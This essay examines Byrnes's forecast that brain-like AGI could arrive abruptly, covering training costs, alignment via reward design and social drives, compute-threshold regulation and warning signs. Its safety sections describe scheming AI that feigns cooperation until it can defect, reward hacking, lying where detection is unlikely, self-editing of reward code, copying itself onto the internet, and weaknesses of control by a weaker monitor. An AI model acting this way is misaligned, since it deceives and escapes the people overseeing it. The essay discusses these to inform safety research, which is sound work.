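The need for real-world experience slows training much less if copies of the system can share it. Tesla gathered its hundreds of millions of driving hours at ordinary speed because so many cars were on the road at once. Similarly, 1,000 robots could gather a year's worth of experience in about nine hours. Human speed sets a firm limit only when the experience has to come in order, as in a long project with colleagues, where each decision depends on how they reacted to the last one.

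### Runs that have to be repeated

Developers of a new method may need several full training runs to get it right. The two years that Byrnes allows for the transition is enough time for 52 consecutive two-week runs, ten 73-day runs, or one 14-month run. Developers can also train many versions at once, since ten H100s are cheap, but they can use the lessons of one round only after it finishes.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, estimates how much repeated training would slow AI that improves itself. In its central case, software efficiency has to double about five times without retraining, or six times with retraining, before the pace of progress doubles. Five of the six doublings make the AI more capable, and developers use the other to train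 an equally capable AI with half the computation, which halves the training time. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer.

Retraining causes a longer delay if automation of AI research arrives suddenly while training runs are still long. The note models a first run of 100 days, after which AI does all the research. Without retraining, the modeled capabilities would grow without limit in about 5 months, though in reality something would eventually stop that growth. With retraining, it would take about 16 months. In the most aggressive version, retraining increases the time from 1.3 months to 4.6, or to 3.2 if the first run takes 30 days.

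Byrnes expects a steep rise even without AI researchers, so the aggressive version matches his view more closely, and its 4.6-month figure is well within his two years. But the calculation assumes that halving the arithmetic halves the length of a training run. If the system has to go through its experience in order, more efficient software no longer shortens the run, and Forethought acknowledges that retraining could then slow progress much more.

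Byrnes's answer to the problem of long runs is that developers would shorten them before they ran one in full. Why would anyone run a year-long training, he asks, when a few months of work could make the same run much faster? If *w* months of engineering make a run of *T* months *x* times faster, the work pays for itself on the first run when

*w* < *T* × (1 − 1 ÷ *x*)

If developers spent three months making a one-year training run ten times faster, they would have the result in 4.2 months. The same work would not save time on a single 73-day run, but it would if they expected to do two or more. This reasoning applies when the delay comes from inefficient code, but not when it comes from conversations or from lessons that have to wait for earlier ones.

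The timeline also depends on when the engineering takes place. In 2021 Byrnes guessed that it would take 3 to 6 years to turn a student's crude code into polished software that runs on many chips. He started from the seven years between AlexNet and GPT-2, then shortened the estimate because the data centres and trained engineers already exist. A commenter replied that he and two colleagues had done something similar for a new algorithm in less than a year, using an old laptop. Byrnes now expects most of this work to happen while the method is still obscure, before his two years begin. That requires somebody to put serious effort into speeding up a program that has not yet impressed anyone. A small group that believes in its idea could plausibly do this, and researchers often speed up their code to finish their experiments sooner.

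Unlike parents, developers can also restart from a saved copy. Suppose they save the system at every stage, and at the equivalent of age 20 they find a fault that began after age 15. At 100 times human speed, repeating the last five years from the age-15 copy takes 18 days, while repeating all 20 takes 73. This works for faults caused by bad experiences or by settings that matter late in training. But a change to the learning rule or the wiring might make the saved connections useless, and the new version would then have to start from nothing.

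Even then, the developers would still have recordings of the earlier run. They could replay a year of real-world interaction to the new version as fast as the hardware allowed, although it would learn less from the recordings than from its own actions, because it would have acted differently from the earlier version.

In the shortest version of Byrnes's forecast, a single training run takes a system from its first impressive result to superintelligence, perhaps within the same week. If the system first impressed people at the equivalent of age 15 and reached superintelligence at the equivalent of age 20, it would have to run at about 260 times human speed to cover those five years in a week. At 100 times human speed, it would take about 18 days.

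### Which limit binds

Computation and experience in order overlap, so the slower of the two sets the length of a run, and contact at human speed adds to it:

| Assumptions | Length of one run | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^22 FLOP on one gaming card at 10^14 FLOP/s | 6.3 years | Hardware |
| 2 × 10^22 FLOP on ten H100s, with experience that copies can divide freely | 23 days | Hardware |
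| 2 × 10^22 FLOP on ten H100s, with all experience in order at 100 times human speed | 73 days | Order |
| 10^24 FLOP on ten H100s | 3.2 years | Hardware |
| 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s, with all experience in order at 100 times human speed | 73 days | Order |
| Enough chips, but 5% of childhood at human speed and impossible to share | 14 months | Real-world contact |

Money can solve the hardware problem in every row where it appears. A group with ten chips and a three-year run would rent more chips or find a partner, so hardware would delay a small team much more than a large company. Experience that must come in order would delay both equally, but runs of 73 days would still allow several attempts within Byrnes's two years. Only a substantial amount of real-world contact that copies can't share casts serious doubt on his forecast. If runs took 14 months, the developers could reach superintelligence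 in two years only if the first attempt succeeded or they could repair a saved copy.

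## What it would mean for safety work and regulation

A sudden arrival would be more worrying if the new system didn't care about people. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that unless someone has a new idea first, a brain-like AGI will pursue its goals without caring whether anyone lives or dies, and will act cooperative until it can get away with doing otherwise. AI safety researchers call an AI misaligned when it has goals its makers didn't intend, and they call this kind of pretence scheming.

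### Why an imitator is safer than a planner

Because LLMs learn mostly by imitating human writing, the argument goes, they pick up people's motives along with their skills. In that writing, a kind act is seldom the first step of a scheme, so an LLM that has learned to write kindly will mostly stay kind when the situation changes. A brain-like system would instead choose actions as part of a plan, and it would favour the kinds of plan that its training had rewarded.

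Such a system could watch people all day without coming to share their motives. Byrnes imagines it seeing a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. It learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that queuing gets it for him, but it will join the queue only if it already wants ice cream. Understanding other people's feelings doesn't change this, since hunters and soldiers use such understanding to kill. Most people absorb more than facts from watching Ahmed, because they have innate drives to sympathise and fit in. Byrnes thinks these drives are so common that people mistake them for a natural result of intelligence.

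Later training can weaken the kindness that an LLM gets from human text. Byrnes divides LLM behaviour into lasting kindness, kindness that precedes a betrayal, and erratic behaviour. Suppose lasting kindness is 20 times as common as the treacherous kind after pretraining (an invented figure). Training on human approval removes most of the erratic behaviour but doesn't change the ratio, because the person judging can't tell the two kinds of kindness apart. Training on whether a task succeeded can change the ratio, because cheating sometimes succeeds. If five rounds of such training each reduced the ratio by a factor of 1.5, it would fall to 20 ÷ 1.5^5, or about 2.6 to 1. A brain-like system that never imitated people wouldn't start with a favourable ratio.

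The argument is theoretical, and Byrnes admits that accepting it requires people to distrust their experience of both humans and chatbots. It also depends on how developers train the system. If they build the hybrid Greenblatt expects, trained with a large amount of imitation, it might acquire some human motives too.

### What the reward would teach

In reinforcement learning, a small piece of code called the reward function scores what the system does. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes imagines swapping AlphaZero's +1 for winning with its −1 for losing, which would make the same program superhuman at losing.

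It is hard to write a reward for honesty because the code can only punish lies that it detects. Suppose a lie gains the system *g*, and it pays a penalty *c* with probability *q*, the chance that somebody notices. On average the lie earns

*g* − *q* × *c*

Lying therefore increases expected reward whenever *q* is below *g* ÷ *c*. If the penalty is 100 times the gain, that means a chance of discovery under 1%, and a penalty of 1,000 times the gain only lowers the limit to 0.1%. A capable system that can tell which situations fall below the limit will learn to lie in them. Byrnes calls rewards "behaviorist" if they depend only on outward actions and their results. *Reward Function Design* (2025) collects his reasons for thinking that such rewards, which include almost all those in the research literature, eventually lead to scheming.

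Simple programs already exploit badly written rewards. One paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. LLM developers partly avoid this by training a second network to predict which answers people will like and using its predictions as the reward. Byrnes thinks this works because they apply the reward gently and penalise the LLM for moving far from what it learned by imitation. Without these limits, the LLM finds nonsense that the second network rates highly, such as the word "bean" over and over. The nonsense does little harm because learning to produce it makes the LLM less capable. A brain-like system would get its competence from strong reward learning, so Byrnes expects it to exploit such errors intelligently.

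Even a well-written reward would leave a problem, because a planner can't know the reward for something it hasn't tried and has to rely on a learned estimate. For example, many people would find an addictive drug rewarding but never try it because they expect to regret it, so it never changes what they want. An AI might likewise avoid experiences that would change its goals, or it might edit its own reward code. Usually the reward corrects a wrong estimate as soon as the system acts on it, but that is too late if the system has just copied itself onto the internet.

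### Borrowing motives from people

Byrnes is nonetheless more hopeful than Yudkowsky. Evolution could shape what people want only indirectly, by giving them drives such as hunger that act on them over a lifetime. AI developers would write an AI's drives directly, which removes one step at which things could go wrong. Byrnes also thinks a superintelligence could care about more than final outcomes. An AI that wanted people to end up in control might lock them up, gather power and hand it over later, but one that wanted them to stay in control throughout would have to leave them free.

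A commenter doubted that such restraint would last, because an AI that dislikes only its own acts of murder has no reason to give its successor the same dislike. Byrnes replied that an AI that wants the world to keep a certain property, such as people remaining in control, would pass that wish on to its successors.

Human brains show that a reward system can produce compassion, at least in some people. Byrnes guesses that the genome does this with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, and he has spent years trying to identify them. A piece in Asterisk likewise predicts that some of the most relevant insights for alignment will come from studying the brain's innate steering system.

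Byrnes's latest proposal, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), centres on two social drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think of a friend being happy and unpleasant to think of a friend suffering. Approval Reward makes people enjoy the thought that someone they admire thinks well of them. Byrnes believes that Approval Reward also makes people imagine how they look to others many times a day, and that this habit produces pride in being honest or helpful.

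Both drives respond to thoughts, so the reward code would have to read the system's internal state. Byrnes uses a spider to explain why brains respond to thoughts. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, people could stop the feeling by closing their eyes. They still feel uneasy with their eyes closed because the brain's reward circuits also react to the belief that a spider is near. Programmers might let an AGI watch many videos of people, find the concepts it forms for human emotions, and connect those concepts to the reward.

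Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because a powerful AI that wanted only to maximise pleasure might strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip. Approval Reward is meant to prevent this by making the AI respect people's preferences and take pride in following norms. But that restraint may depend on a fear of discovery, which would disappear once the AI was too powerful for anyone to catch. The AI might also care about the wrong things, such as the welfare of teddy bears, or gradually change society's norms until they allowed whatever it wanted.

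Byrnes currently favours an AGI that takes pride in working out the truth and telling people, even when they don't want to hear it. He compares two ways it could develop this pride to two ways of becoming a proud wine expert. One person takes up wine because his friends admire it, while another loves wine and comes to admire people who share his enthusiasm. An AGI that took the first route would learn to impress the people it admired, and seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. The second route could start from an innate dislike of confusion. Byrnes would then ask the AGI how to protect the world from other, more dangerous AIs. He expects this plan to fail, partly because people might ignore the advice, but he can't think of a better one.

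Other people doubt that safe motives have to be human-like. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives need only produce safe behaviour in the situations where it actually has a chance to go rogue. That standard is easier to meet, but developers would struggle to list those situations for a system that nobody has used.

A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 proposal suggested making AIs so averse to risk that they would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied that such an AI would be tempted to collect the payment for advice that sounded good but didn't work. If it wanted protection from a rogue AI for its own sake, it might judge that escaping and dealing with the rogue AI on its own was safer than persuading people.

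### What an abrupt arrival would take away

LLM companies learn about many faults from their users and try to correct them in the next version. If Byrnes is right that nobody will sell a brain-like system before it becomes superintelligent, its developers will not be able to learn about its faults from users before then.

Laboratory tests would also be less informative. A system that keeps learning may fail a test on Monday and work out the answer by Friday, so a test can't establish what it will be able to do later. Its motives may also shift as it thinks of new options. Some researchers hope that a weaker, trusted AI could check a small sample of a stronger one's decisions. Byrnes imagines a system that has spent six months planning a new company. To judge a single decision, the checker would need to know much of what the system had learned in those months, so checking 0.1% of the decisions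 could take almost as much work as checking them all. Learning the same new ideas might also change the checker's own motives.

Developers might hope to use early brain-like systems for safety research. A misaligned one would at best try to impress them, and Byrnes points out that incorrect safety proposals can convince people, citing the constant disagreement among experts as evidence. He also argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that by the time such a system could contribute to the research, developers would need only a little more trial and error to turn it into a superintelligence, but would still need difficult new ideas to make it safe. A developer who stopped to do the safety work could lose the lead to one who didn't.

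Governments and rival companies would have months to react, if they knew what was happening. Christiano hopes that well-behaved AIs will already have taken most of the opportunities that a dangerous AI could use to gain power, such as unprotected computers and profitable investments. Byrnes answers that five years of widespread, mediocre AI might leave nothing for another mediocre AI to exploit while still leaving an enormous amount for a superintelligence. In a slower transition, defenders would also improve at each step, but Byrnes thinks the steps would have to be far more gradual than he finds plausible for this to make a difference.

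He concludes that people must work out the reward function, test procedures and secure testing environments while brain-like AI still looks irrelevant. He thinks this is possible because researchers can study brains now.

### Whether methods made for LLMs would carry over

In a reply to *Foom & Doom 2*, Greenblatt said he expected three of the main safety methods to carry over to brain-like AGI: training on human approval, interpretability (finding out what the numbers inside a network represent) and control (limiting and monitoring an AI on the assumption that it may be hostile).

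Training on human approval would help least with a system that learned everything from rewards, because it relies on the restraint that imitation provides. Control depends less on how an AI learned, because a locked-down computer limits any program, but it has to hold against a system that may become much smarter within weeks. Interpretability has the best prospects, and Byrnes's plan may depend on it, since someone has to find the system's concepts of human emotions before connecting them to the reward.

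Much of the optimism among people who work on LLMs doesn't carry over to brain-like AI. *How hard a problem is alignment* attributes its author's falling estimate of the danger mainly to the properties of LLMs and to progress in aligning them. Even so, the author guesses that alignment work is only 10% to 20% complete, doesn't expect the field to finish in time, and wants the field's growth rate to more than double.

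One objection to Byrnes's programme is that preparing for an unknown design may be a waste. Greenblatt thinks the next kind of AI probably won't be brain-like, and if he is right, research on the brain's social circuits would lose much of its value. Research on rewards would keep more of its value because it applies to any system that gets its abilities mainly from reinforcement learning, including the designs proposed by LeCun and by the reinforcement-learning pioneers Richard Sutton and David Silver. It would also apply to LLMs if companies came to rely less on imitation to train them.

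Suppose, using invented numbers, that the next powerful AI has a 30% chance of being brain-like, a 30% chance of being some other reward-driven design and a 40% chance of being an LLM much like today's. Work on social circuits would then have a 30% chance of mattering, and work on rewards a 60% chance, because it applies to both of the first two designs. These chances seem high compared with the effort going into the work. Byrnes says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and nearly all the rest on how to maximise it. He considers the proposals of LeCun, Hawkins, and Silver and Sutton cursory and flawed, and says most others in the field don't propose anything.

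Preparation done now is also worth most if brain-like AI arrives abruptly, so even someone who thinks that unlikely has a reason to start early. If it arrives gradually, later researchers will have real systems to experiment on and will learn much faster than anyone can now. They won't get that chance if it arrives abruptly.

LLMs can help in the meantime, which Byrnes welcomes, though he expects them to remain tools. Even agents with poor judgement, like those that Kirgis and colleagues tested, could build small reinforcement-learning programs and use them to test hundreds of rewards, while people chose which rewards to try and interpreted the results.

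Byrnes doesn't think building AGI out of LLMs would be a safe alternative, because such AGIs might invent the more dangerous, brain-like kind. He also expects that getting LLMs to AGI would require more reinforcement learning and less imitation, which would remove the reason he trusts today's models more.

### Rules that count computation or revenue

Most current rules for advanced AI identify dangerous projects by their size. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. All general-purpose models carry lighter duties, such as documentation. The European Commission's indicative test for whether a model is general-purpose is that its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images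 or video. Byrnes's figure for training a brain-like AGI, 2 × 10^22 FLOP, is 1/500 of the first threshold and a fifth of the second.

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 has a revenue threshold of $500 million. A startup like Flourish could raise $500 million without meeting it, because investment isn't revenue. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police".

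| Test | Startup, 2 × 10^22 FLOP | Startup, 10^24 FLOP | Large LLM company, 2 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk (10^25 FLOP) | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| EU indicative threshold (10^23 FLOP) | Not met | Met, if it generates language | Not met |
| Illinois revenue test ($500 million) | Not met | Not met | Met |
| White House accord | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | Covered if it signed |

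If Byrnes's figure is right, no binding test in the table would cover a startup. The European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, however little computation it took. But somebody would first have to notice the model, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. Byrnes expects the whole transition to happen at that stage.

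A system that kept learning might cross the lower threshold later, if regulators counted that learning as training. Ten H100s at peak speed would add the missing 8 × 10^22 FLOP in about 93 days, but they would take 32 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Lowering the thresholds would create other problems. Ten H100s can do 10^22 FLOP in 12 days, so a limit at that level would cover many ordinary projects in universities and small companies. Byrnes thinks governments are very unlikely to regulate people who experiment with toy models and publish the results. He mentions that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but that it spread anyway and the courts struck the restrictions down. He sees some value in smaller measures, such as assuring AI companies that they can cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law.

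Compute thresholds would work much better if the first version were inefficient. Greenblatt expects it to need about 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime. Even 1,000 times Byrnes's low figure is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold for systemic risk. Regulators would then learn of the project if its developers meant to sell the system in Europe. As developers made the method more efficient, later versions would fall below the threshold, so regulators would get a warning but could not rely on the rule to control those versions.

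### What to publish

Safety researchers who study how the brain learns may help somebody build the system they fear. Byrnes tries to avoid this by studying the innate drives and keeping quiet about his ideas on the cortex. Seth Herd, who modelled the brain for more than 15 years before turning to AI safety, writes that concern about AGI made him "reluctant to publish my best ideas". But research on drives could also make such a system easier to build, because a brain-like learner may need a well-chosen sequence of rewards to become competent.

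Most people working towards brain-like AI publish promptly and openly. Byrnes's examples in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* are Hawkins, LeCun, Sutton, nearly everyone in universities, and his own employer, Astera. If one group succeeded, he would expect many others to follow within a year or two, and possibly within months. He says most of these researchers either dismiss the danger of human extinction or believe in a plan to prevent it that he considers inadequate. Astera employs both Byrnes, to work on safety, and Dileep George, to lead its attempt to build brain-like AI.

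Publishing also lets outsiders find errors in safety proposals, and Byrnes says his own ideas badly need scrutiny. A reasonable compromise would be to publish work on how to make rewards safe, hold back any learning rule that works unusually well, and ask a few trusted colleagues about anything in between. This would slow the spread of dangerous ideas only if other groups did the same.

Public campaigns against LLMs create a related problem, because a researcher who wants to replace LLMs with something more powerful can agree with every criticism and present the replacement as safer. Byrnes says that almost everyone he can think of who does this kind of research already describes it in safety-sounding terms such as "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability". He believes they are sincere but mistaken, and expects them to persuade regulators.

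Campaigners could avoid this by warning about any AI that can outthink people, whatever its design. Byrnes imagines them answering that they gave that warning for decades and almost nobody listened until people could try LLMs for themselves. He has no good reply. He asks readers who accept his argument not to start their own, more careful project to build brain-like AGI. OpenAI began with much the same intention, and he thinks each new competitor has made the situation worse.

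## When it might come and what warning there would be

Most forecasts of AGI, including surveys of when it will arrive, combine the chances of reaching it through LLMs, brain-like systems or anything else, so they can't be used to estimate when brain-like AGI might arrive. Few people have given dates or odds for brain-like AGI, and their estimates are personal judgements.

Byrnes's 2025 estimate of "probably 5 to 25 years" covers 2030 to 2050, and in *Foom & Doom 1* he defends both ends of the range. He argues that it could happen as early as 2030 because LLMs didn't exist at the start of 2018 and GPT-4 came out in 2023. Companies also had to build huge data centres and train many engineers in those five years, which he thinks the next kind of AI won't require. He argues that it could take until 2050 because some problems, like the Riemann hypothesis, stay unsolved for a long time even when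 many able people want the answer. He doubts that anyone will succeed in under five years, but he bases this on his own sense of how far researchers have got, which outsiders can't check.

In the LLM example, the five years after researchers published the Transformer in 2017 show only how long companies took to develop a method they already had. Nobody has found the cortical algorithm yet, and the example can't show how long that will take.

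Byrnes spends little time on the date because he thinks even 25 years is close enough to require planning now, as it is for retirement or climate change. He estimates that if AGI were 25 years away, he would still be much more likely to die because of superintelligence than from all other causes combined.

### The odds if LLMs stall

The commenter who estimated that a lifetime's worth of computation would cost $200,000 in 2025 and $30,000 in 2030 thinks that cheap computation and higher spending on AI research justify at most about a 25% chance of AGI by 2035. He puts the chance at about 20% if progress in LLMs fizzles out. His forecast draws on those prices, at which $10 million buys about 50 such runs in 2025 and about 330 in 2030. If AGI arrives around the time when researchers can afford many experiments at this scale, 2025 to 2035 is a likely period.

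If the yearly chance stayed constant, the commenter's 20% chance of AGI within ten years would become 43% within 25, and 25% would become 51%, which isn't far below Byrnes's "probably". But these figures cover AGI by any route, and brain-like AI would account for only part of them. Another critic of Byrnes gives a 65% chance that LLMs will be the main basis of AGI if it arrives before 2035, which leaves 35% for brain-like AI and all other designs combined.

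A third commenter, by contrast, thinks the success of LLMs is the only reason anyone expects AGI very soon. If LLMs turn out not to lead there, he would breathe "a big sigh of relief", because he sees no compelling reason to expect a much better method within 5 or 10 years. He argues that neuroscience is an old field that hasn't found a core algorithm in the brain, and that there may not be one.

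A shortage of computing power explains only part of that long search. A run at Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 FLOP cost about $200,000 at 2019 prices. If he is right about the hardware, researchers have been able to afford the experiment for seven years but haven't known which algorithm to run.

### Who is looking now

Flourish, the best-funded startup with this aim, shows how far the search has got. Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon founded it in 2025. Reardon started the Internet Explorer project at Microsoft, later earned a doctorate in neuroscience, and sold Meta a company whose wristband turns nerve signals into computer commands. *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (Bloomberg Law, April 2026) reported that Flourish was talking to investors. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) cites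 a June report in Wired that it had raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Bezos. Lux Capital, one of the main investors, employs Reardon as a venture partner, so the valuation is not an entirely independent opinion of his idea.

*Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars* describes the company's goal as finding the fundamental algorithm of thought. Flourish bases its commercial argument on electricity, saying that a server-grade graphics card uses 30 times as much energy as the brain, which would be about 600 watts against 20. i-SCOOP's *flourish ai the 500m bet on brain inspired intelligence* gives the target for Flourish's own system as 20 to 50 watts. Comparing one card with one brain doesn't show how many cards it would take to do what a brain does. A program that ran today's kind of AI on 50 watts would be very valuable commercially even if it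 weren't AGI.

Flourish's method starts with connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. It plans to equip its laboratory with electron microscopes and to study cortical columns. According to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*, Flourish wants to use what such maps reveal to develop new algorithms that run on existing or future chips. Intel's Loihi programme instead builds chips that imitate neurons. Most pairs of neurons in a brain have no direct connection, and each neuron fires only when its input passes a threshold, whereas an ordinary artificial network does arithmetic throughout the network for every input.

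Electron microscopes show preserved tissue at a single moment, so they can reveal which neurons connect but not the rule by which connections change. The forecast depends on that rule, which researchers would have to get from experiments on living tissue or from guesses that they test in software. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news site, also cites research in which a network based on the fruit fly was ten times as efficient as a Transformer. The result may show that copying biological wiring saves energy, but because a fly has no cortex, it is no evidence that anyone is closer to the cortical algorithm.

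The startup Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years and, according to RBC-Ukraine, a full analogue of the human brain in 7 to 10 years. That would mean a breakthrough by 2031 and the full system between 2033 and 2036, early in Byrnes's range. These are the company's own targets, and the reports of them rely on the same Wired article.

Flourish wants to sell something much sooner, a model that keeps learning while people use it on their own devices. It is designing a memory modelled on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that stores new experiences, and is talking to a chipmaker. This plan is more public than Byrnes expects from developers of brain-like AI, who he thinks will probably release little before superintelligence, except perhaps in a niche such as robotics. But an assistant that remembers its user could be an ordinary network with a better memory, so outsiders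 would learn little from its release about the search for the algorithm. i-SCOOP reports that Flourish had no product, benchmark or released model when the funding round closed.

Astera, which funds Dileep George's group, and the Thousand Brains Project, which is still developing Monty, have the same general aim. All of this spending is small compared with spending on mainstream AI. According to The Next Web, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest more than $650 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026. At that rate, they would spend Flourish's $500 million in about seven hours.

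### Whether money and LLMs speed up the search

Flourish has a team of more than 20 specialists. If each cost $1 million a year, $500 million would pay 20 of them for 25 years. It could instead buy thousands of training runs at the scale of a human lifetime. Money is therefore unlikely to limit the company soon, and whether its funding speeds up the discovery depends on whether the missing idea will come from better maps and more experiments. The money would matter more after a discovery, when 20 people could do the 30 person-years of work at the top of Byrnes's range in 18 months.

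Investment in AI could slow the search. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* cited the claim by François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, that OpenAI set progress towards AGI back by five to ten years by ending the open publication of leading research and drawing everyone's attention to LLMs. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* also predicts that leading companies will avoid risky alternatives as long as LLMs improve with scale. Another commenter thinks the growth in computing power must slow around 2030 to 2032, when more chips will require new factories, and that easily available training data will run short around then. If LLMs haven't automated AI research by that time, he would take it as strong evidence that AI needs a new paradigm. The industry's largest budgets could then move to the search within months.

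LLM assistants may already be speeding it up, but only for the parts of the work they can do. If they make a share *f* of the work ten times faster and leave the rest unchanged, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ 10)

If LLMs accelerate half of the work, research overall speeds up by a factor of 1.8, and if they accelerate 80%, by a factor of 3.6. A fivefold increase requires them to accelerate 89% of the work. In the earlier calculation from past failures, a fivefold increase raised the chance of a discovery in 25 years from 7% to about 25%.

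A laboratory that studies tissue probably can't reach that share, since using an LLM to write the analysis software doesn't make animals or brain slices respond any faster. Researchers who work only with small programs could come closer. Byrnes thinks progress towards AGI depends mostly on people who play with toy models and publish the results, so coding assistants may help most with the research he considers most dangerous. Somebody still has to choose which theories to try and recognise a promising failure, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were weak at such judgements.

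### Signs to watch for

The most convincing sign would be a small program that learned several unrelated skills from about as much experience as a child gets. It might use the same code to learn to handle objects, follow a conversation and play an unfamiliar game. Observers would need to know that it started from random connections and exactly what data it had used. Otherwise it might be benefiting from pretraining, as GPT-6 Astra probably was when it learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people. They would also have to check that its programmers hadn't built in the answers, since Monty learns objects quickly partly because its makers supplied the geometry. This sign would come late, since on Byrnes's forecast a program this good might be less than two years from superintelligence, and possibly only weeks.

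An earlier sign would be a theory of the cortex whose advantage over standard methods grew with the size of the task. Suppose a Transformer needs 1.5 times as much computation as a brain-like program to get the same result on a small task, 3 times as much on a task ten times larger, and 6 times as much on one ten times larger again. If the trend held for two more tenfold increases, the Transformer would need 24 times as much. Anyone could check the trend from published results, years before the brain-like program did anything impressive.

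But an advantage of this kind may not show in small tests, as Gundlach and colleagues warned, and then few people would fund larger ones. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* points out that Transformers beat convolutional networks at vision only once the task is hard enough. An advantage seen at three sizes may also disappear at the next. Relying on this sign would therefore mean missing some real breakthroughs and raising some false alarms, though checking a false alarm would take only another experiment.

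Outsiders might also notice that a group had stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British journals no longer contained papers on nuclear fission, and concluded that those countries were working on a bomb. Silence is most informative where people normally publish, as most researchers on brain-like AI do. It would mean more from Astera, which has promised to work in the open, than from a company with trade secrets.

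Most groups that stopped publishing would still have ordinary reasons, such as running out of money, changing subject or filing patents. Suppose that two groups a year go quiet for such reasons, that somebody has a 2% chance each year of finding the algorithm, and that the finder goes quiet half of the time. Then only about one silence in 200 would follow a discovery. A group that published its discovery immediately would not give this warning, but everyone could then read the paper.

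### If nobody outside sees it coming

Byrnes thinks there may be no public sign that brain-like AGI is close. He compares the algorithms that will become superintelligence with probabilistic programming, a way of writing statistical models as computer programs. Probabilistic programming beats a few benchmarks, has some commercial uses and enthusiastic supporters, and otherwise gets little attention. He expects brain-like AI to look much the same until very shortly before superintelligence, perhaps even while it earns money in robotics, so even someone watching the right field would see nothing unusual.

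Economic statistics might not give warning either, even if the technology improved gradually. One commenter who expects continual improvement in a new paradigm still expects its usefulness to jump. While people have to check an AI's work, the checking limits how much labour it can save. If a task takes a person an hour and checking it takes 15 minutes, the AI can save at most three quarters of the labour, however good it gets. Once it is reliable enough that nobody needs to check, the remaining labour disappears almost at once. Sales and employment figures would then change suddenly, even though the developers had seen years of small improvements.

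Seth Herd, a brain modeller, hopes that brain-like systems will learn badly before they learn well, and that watching one improve will make people take the danger seriously. He expects slow progress because engineers designed LLMs for the computers that run them, whereas the cortex learns in a way that suits neurons, which have only local information. He therefore doubts that a copy of the cortex's method would be vastly more efficient on today's chips, and expects it to need a lot of experimentation. But he agrees with Byrnes that a system that learns efficiently could improve rapidly with little warning.

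Byrnes's answer, that a system worse than LLMs won't attract attention, applies to the public but not to the people who built it. They would see it go from babbling to sentences and would know roughly how much computation each step took. At a company like Flourish, the staff would know, and perhaps some investors and a chipmaker would too. If Herd is right about the slow start, these people could have months or years to tell others, and everyone else's warning would depend on whether they did.
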